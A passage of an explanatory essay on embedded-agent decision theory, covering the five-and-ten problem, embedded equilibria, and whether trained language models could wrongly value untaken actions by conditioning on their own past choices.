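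Meulemans and colleagues also define an *embedded equilibrium*, in which the agents share a standard for evaluating untaken actions. The standard is a probability distribution over the universes that nature or a designer allows, and the agents use it whenever an action has probability zero. For twins, it can specify that the two always act alike. For the five-and-ten problem, it would have to specify whether rare tens come from slips or from faults, so the theory assumes the answer to the question that the agent got wrong.

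### From ideal agents to trained ones

Meulemans and colleagues see their agents as an idealized version of current foundation models, which are large networks trained to predict sequences that can include both actions and observations. The resemblance is closest before any training on rewards. A language model trained on human text has learned what people write and what tends to follow, but the writers often knew things that aren't in the text. For instance, a model trained on medical notes has learned that a diagnosis usually follows an examination. If the model writes a diagnosis and that diagnosis becomes part of its input, it may continue as though someone had examined the patient.

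Such a model meets condition 3 more naturally than a search program does, because it represents its own next words the same way it represents everything else. But the five-and-ten failure would also require a planner that compares the consequences of each action, either in outside code or in the model's written reasoning.

The guarantees of the theory don't carry over to such a system. Embedded versions of AIXI can't be computed, and Meulemans and colleagues expect that practical approximations will probably lack a grain of truth. Networks also learn by adjusting gradually on batches of data, not by exact Bayesian updating over a single lifetime. But the failure in the normal-or-faulty problem doesn't depend on any of these idealizations. Two hypotheses and one use of Bayes' rule are enough to cause it, and a network that only roughly approximates Bayes' rule could make the same mistake.

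The reason for a low estimate of the $10 depends on what the network has learned. Suppose it was trained only on the records of 1,000 machines, of which 990 took the $5 and the other 10 took the $10 and got nothing. These records contain no evidence that a normal machine would have got anything by taking the $10, so the low estimate would come from missing data, like the stuck Q-learner's false 0. A language model, however, has learned from other text that a 10-dollar bill is worth 10 dollars. If it still predicted 0 after processing the machine's record, information about the agent would have overridden what it had learned about the bill.

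A direct experiment could train a network on such records together with others, labeled "assigned", in which an outside operator had set the action at random. The network would then have the information it needs to distinguish a ten that the machine chose from one that the operator assigned. It should predict 0 for a chosen ten and close to 10 for an assigned one. A planner's choice would then depend on which of these predictions its designer had programmed it to use. The "assigned" label would serve the same function as the *do* operator, without any change to the network.

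Longer inputs could help or hurt. Ortega and colleagues note that delusions matter less when observations are rich enough to reveal the situation. A system that can read its own error logs has less reason to infer from its choice that it has a fault. But a long input may include a long record of the system's own past actions, and in the example, 98 recorded choices of the 5 were enough to make the 10 look worse.

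Developers then train most of these models on rewards. Meulemans and colleagues point out that this stage usually treats the predictive model only as a starting point for the policy. It typically doesn't train the model to predict what the environment will send back. If the model ever takes the 10 dollars during training, the reward makes it more likely to take them again, whatever it would have predicted. Ortega and colleagues observe that in standard reinforcement learning the agent is outside the model of the environment, so its actions already count as interventions.

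Reward can therefore correct a model's choice without correcting its prediction of what that choice is worth. Suppose training raises the model's rate of taking the 10 from zero to 30%. If its model of itself reflects the change, conditioning now values the 10 at about 9.67. If its model of itself still reflects the original text, it may still predict that the 10 would be worthless if it took it. It would then take the 10 out of habit, and the false prediction would do no harm until someone added a planner that relied on it. None of the three papers measures which of these happens in a trained network. The language models that Kundu and colleagues tested did cooperate with players described to them as similar, as the theory predicts. But those models had been trained on text about such dilemmas, and the prompt stated how similar the other player was, so they didn't have to infer it from their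 own actions.
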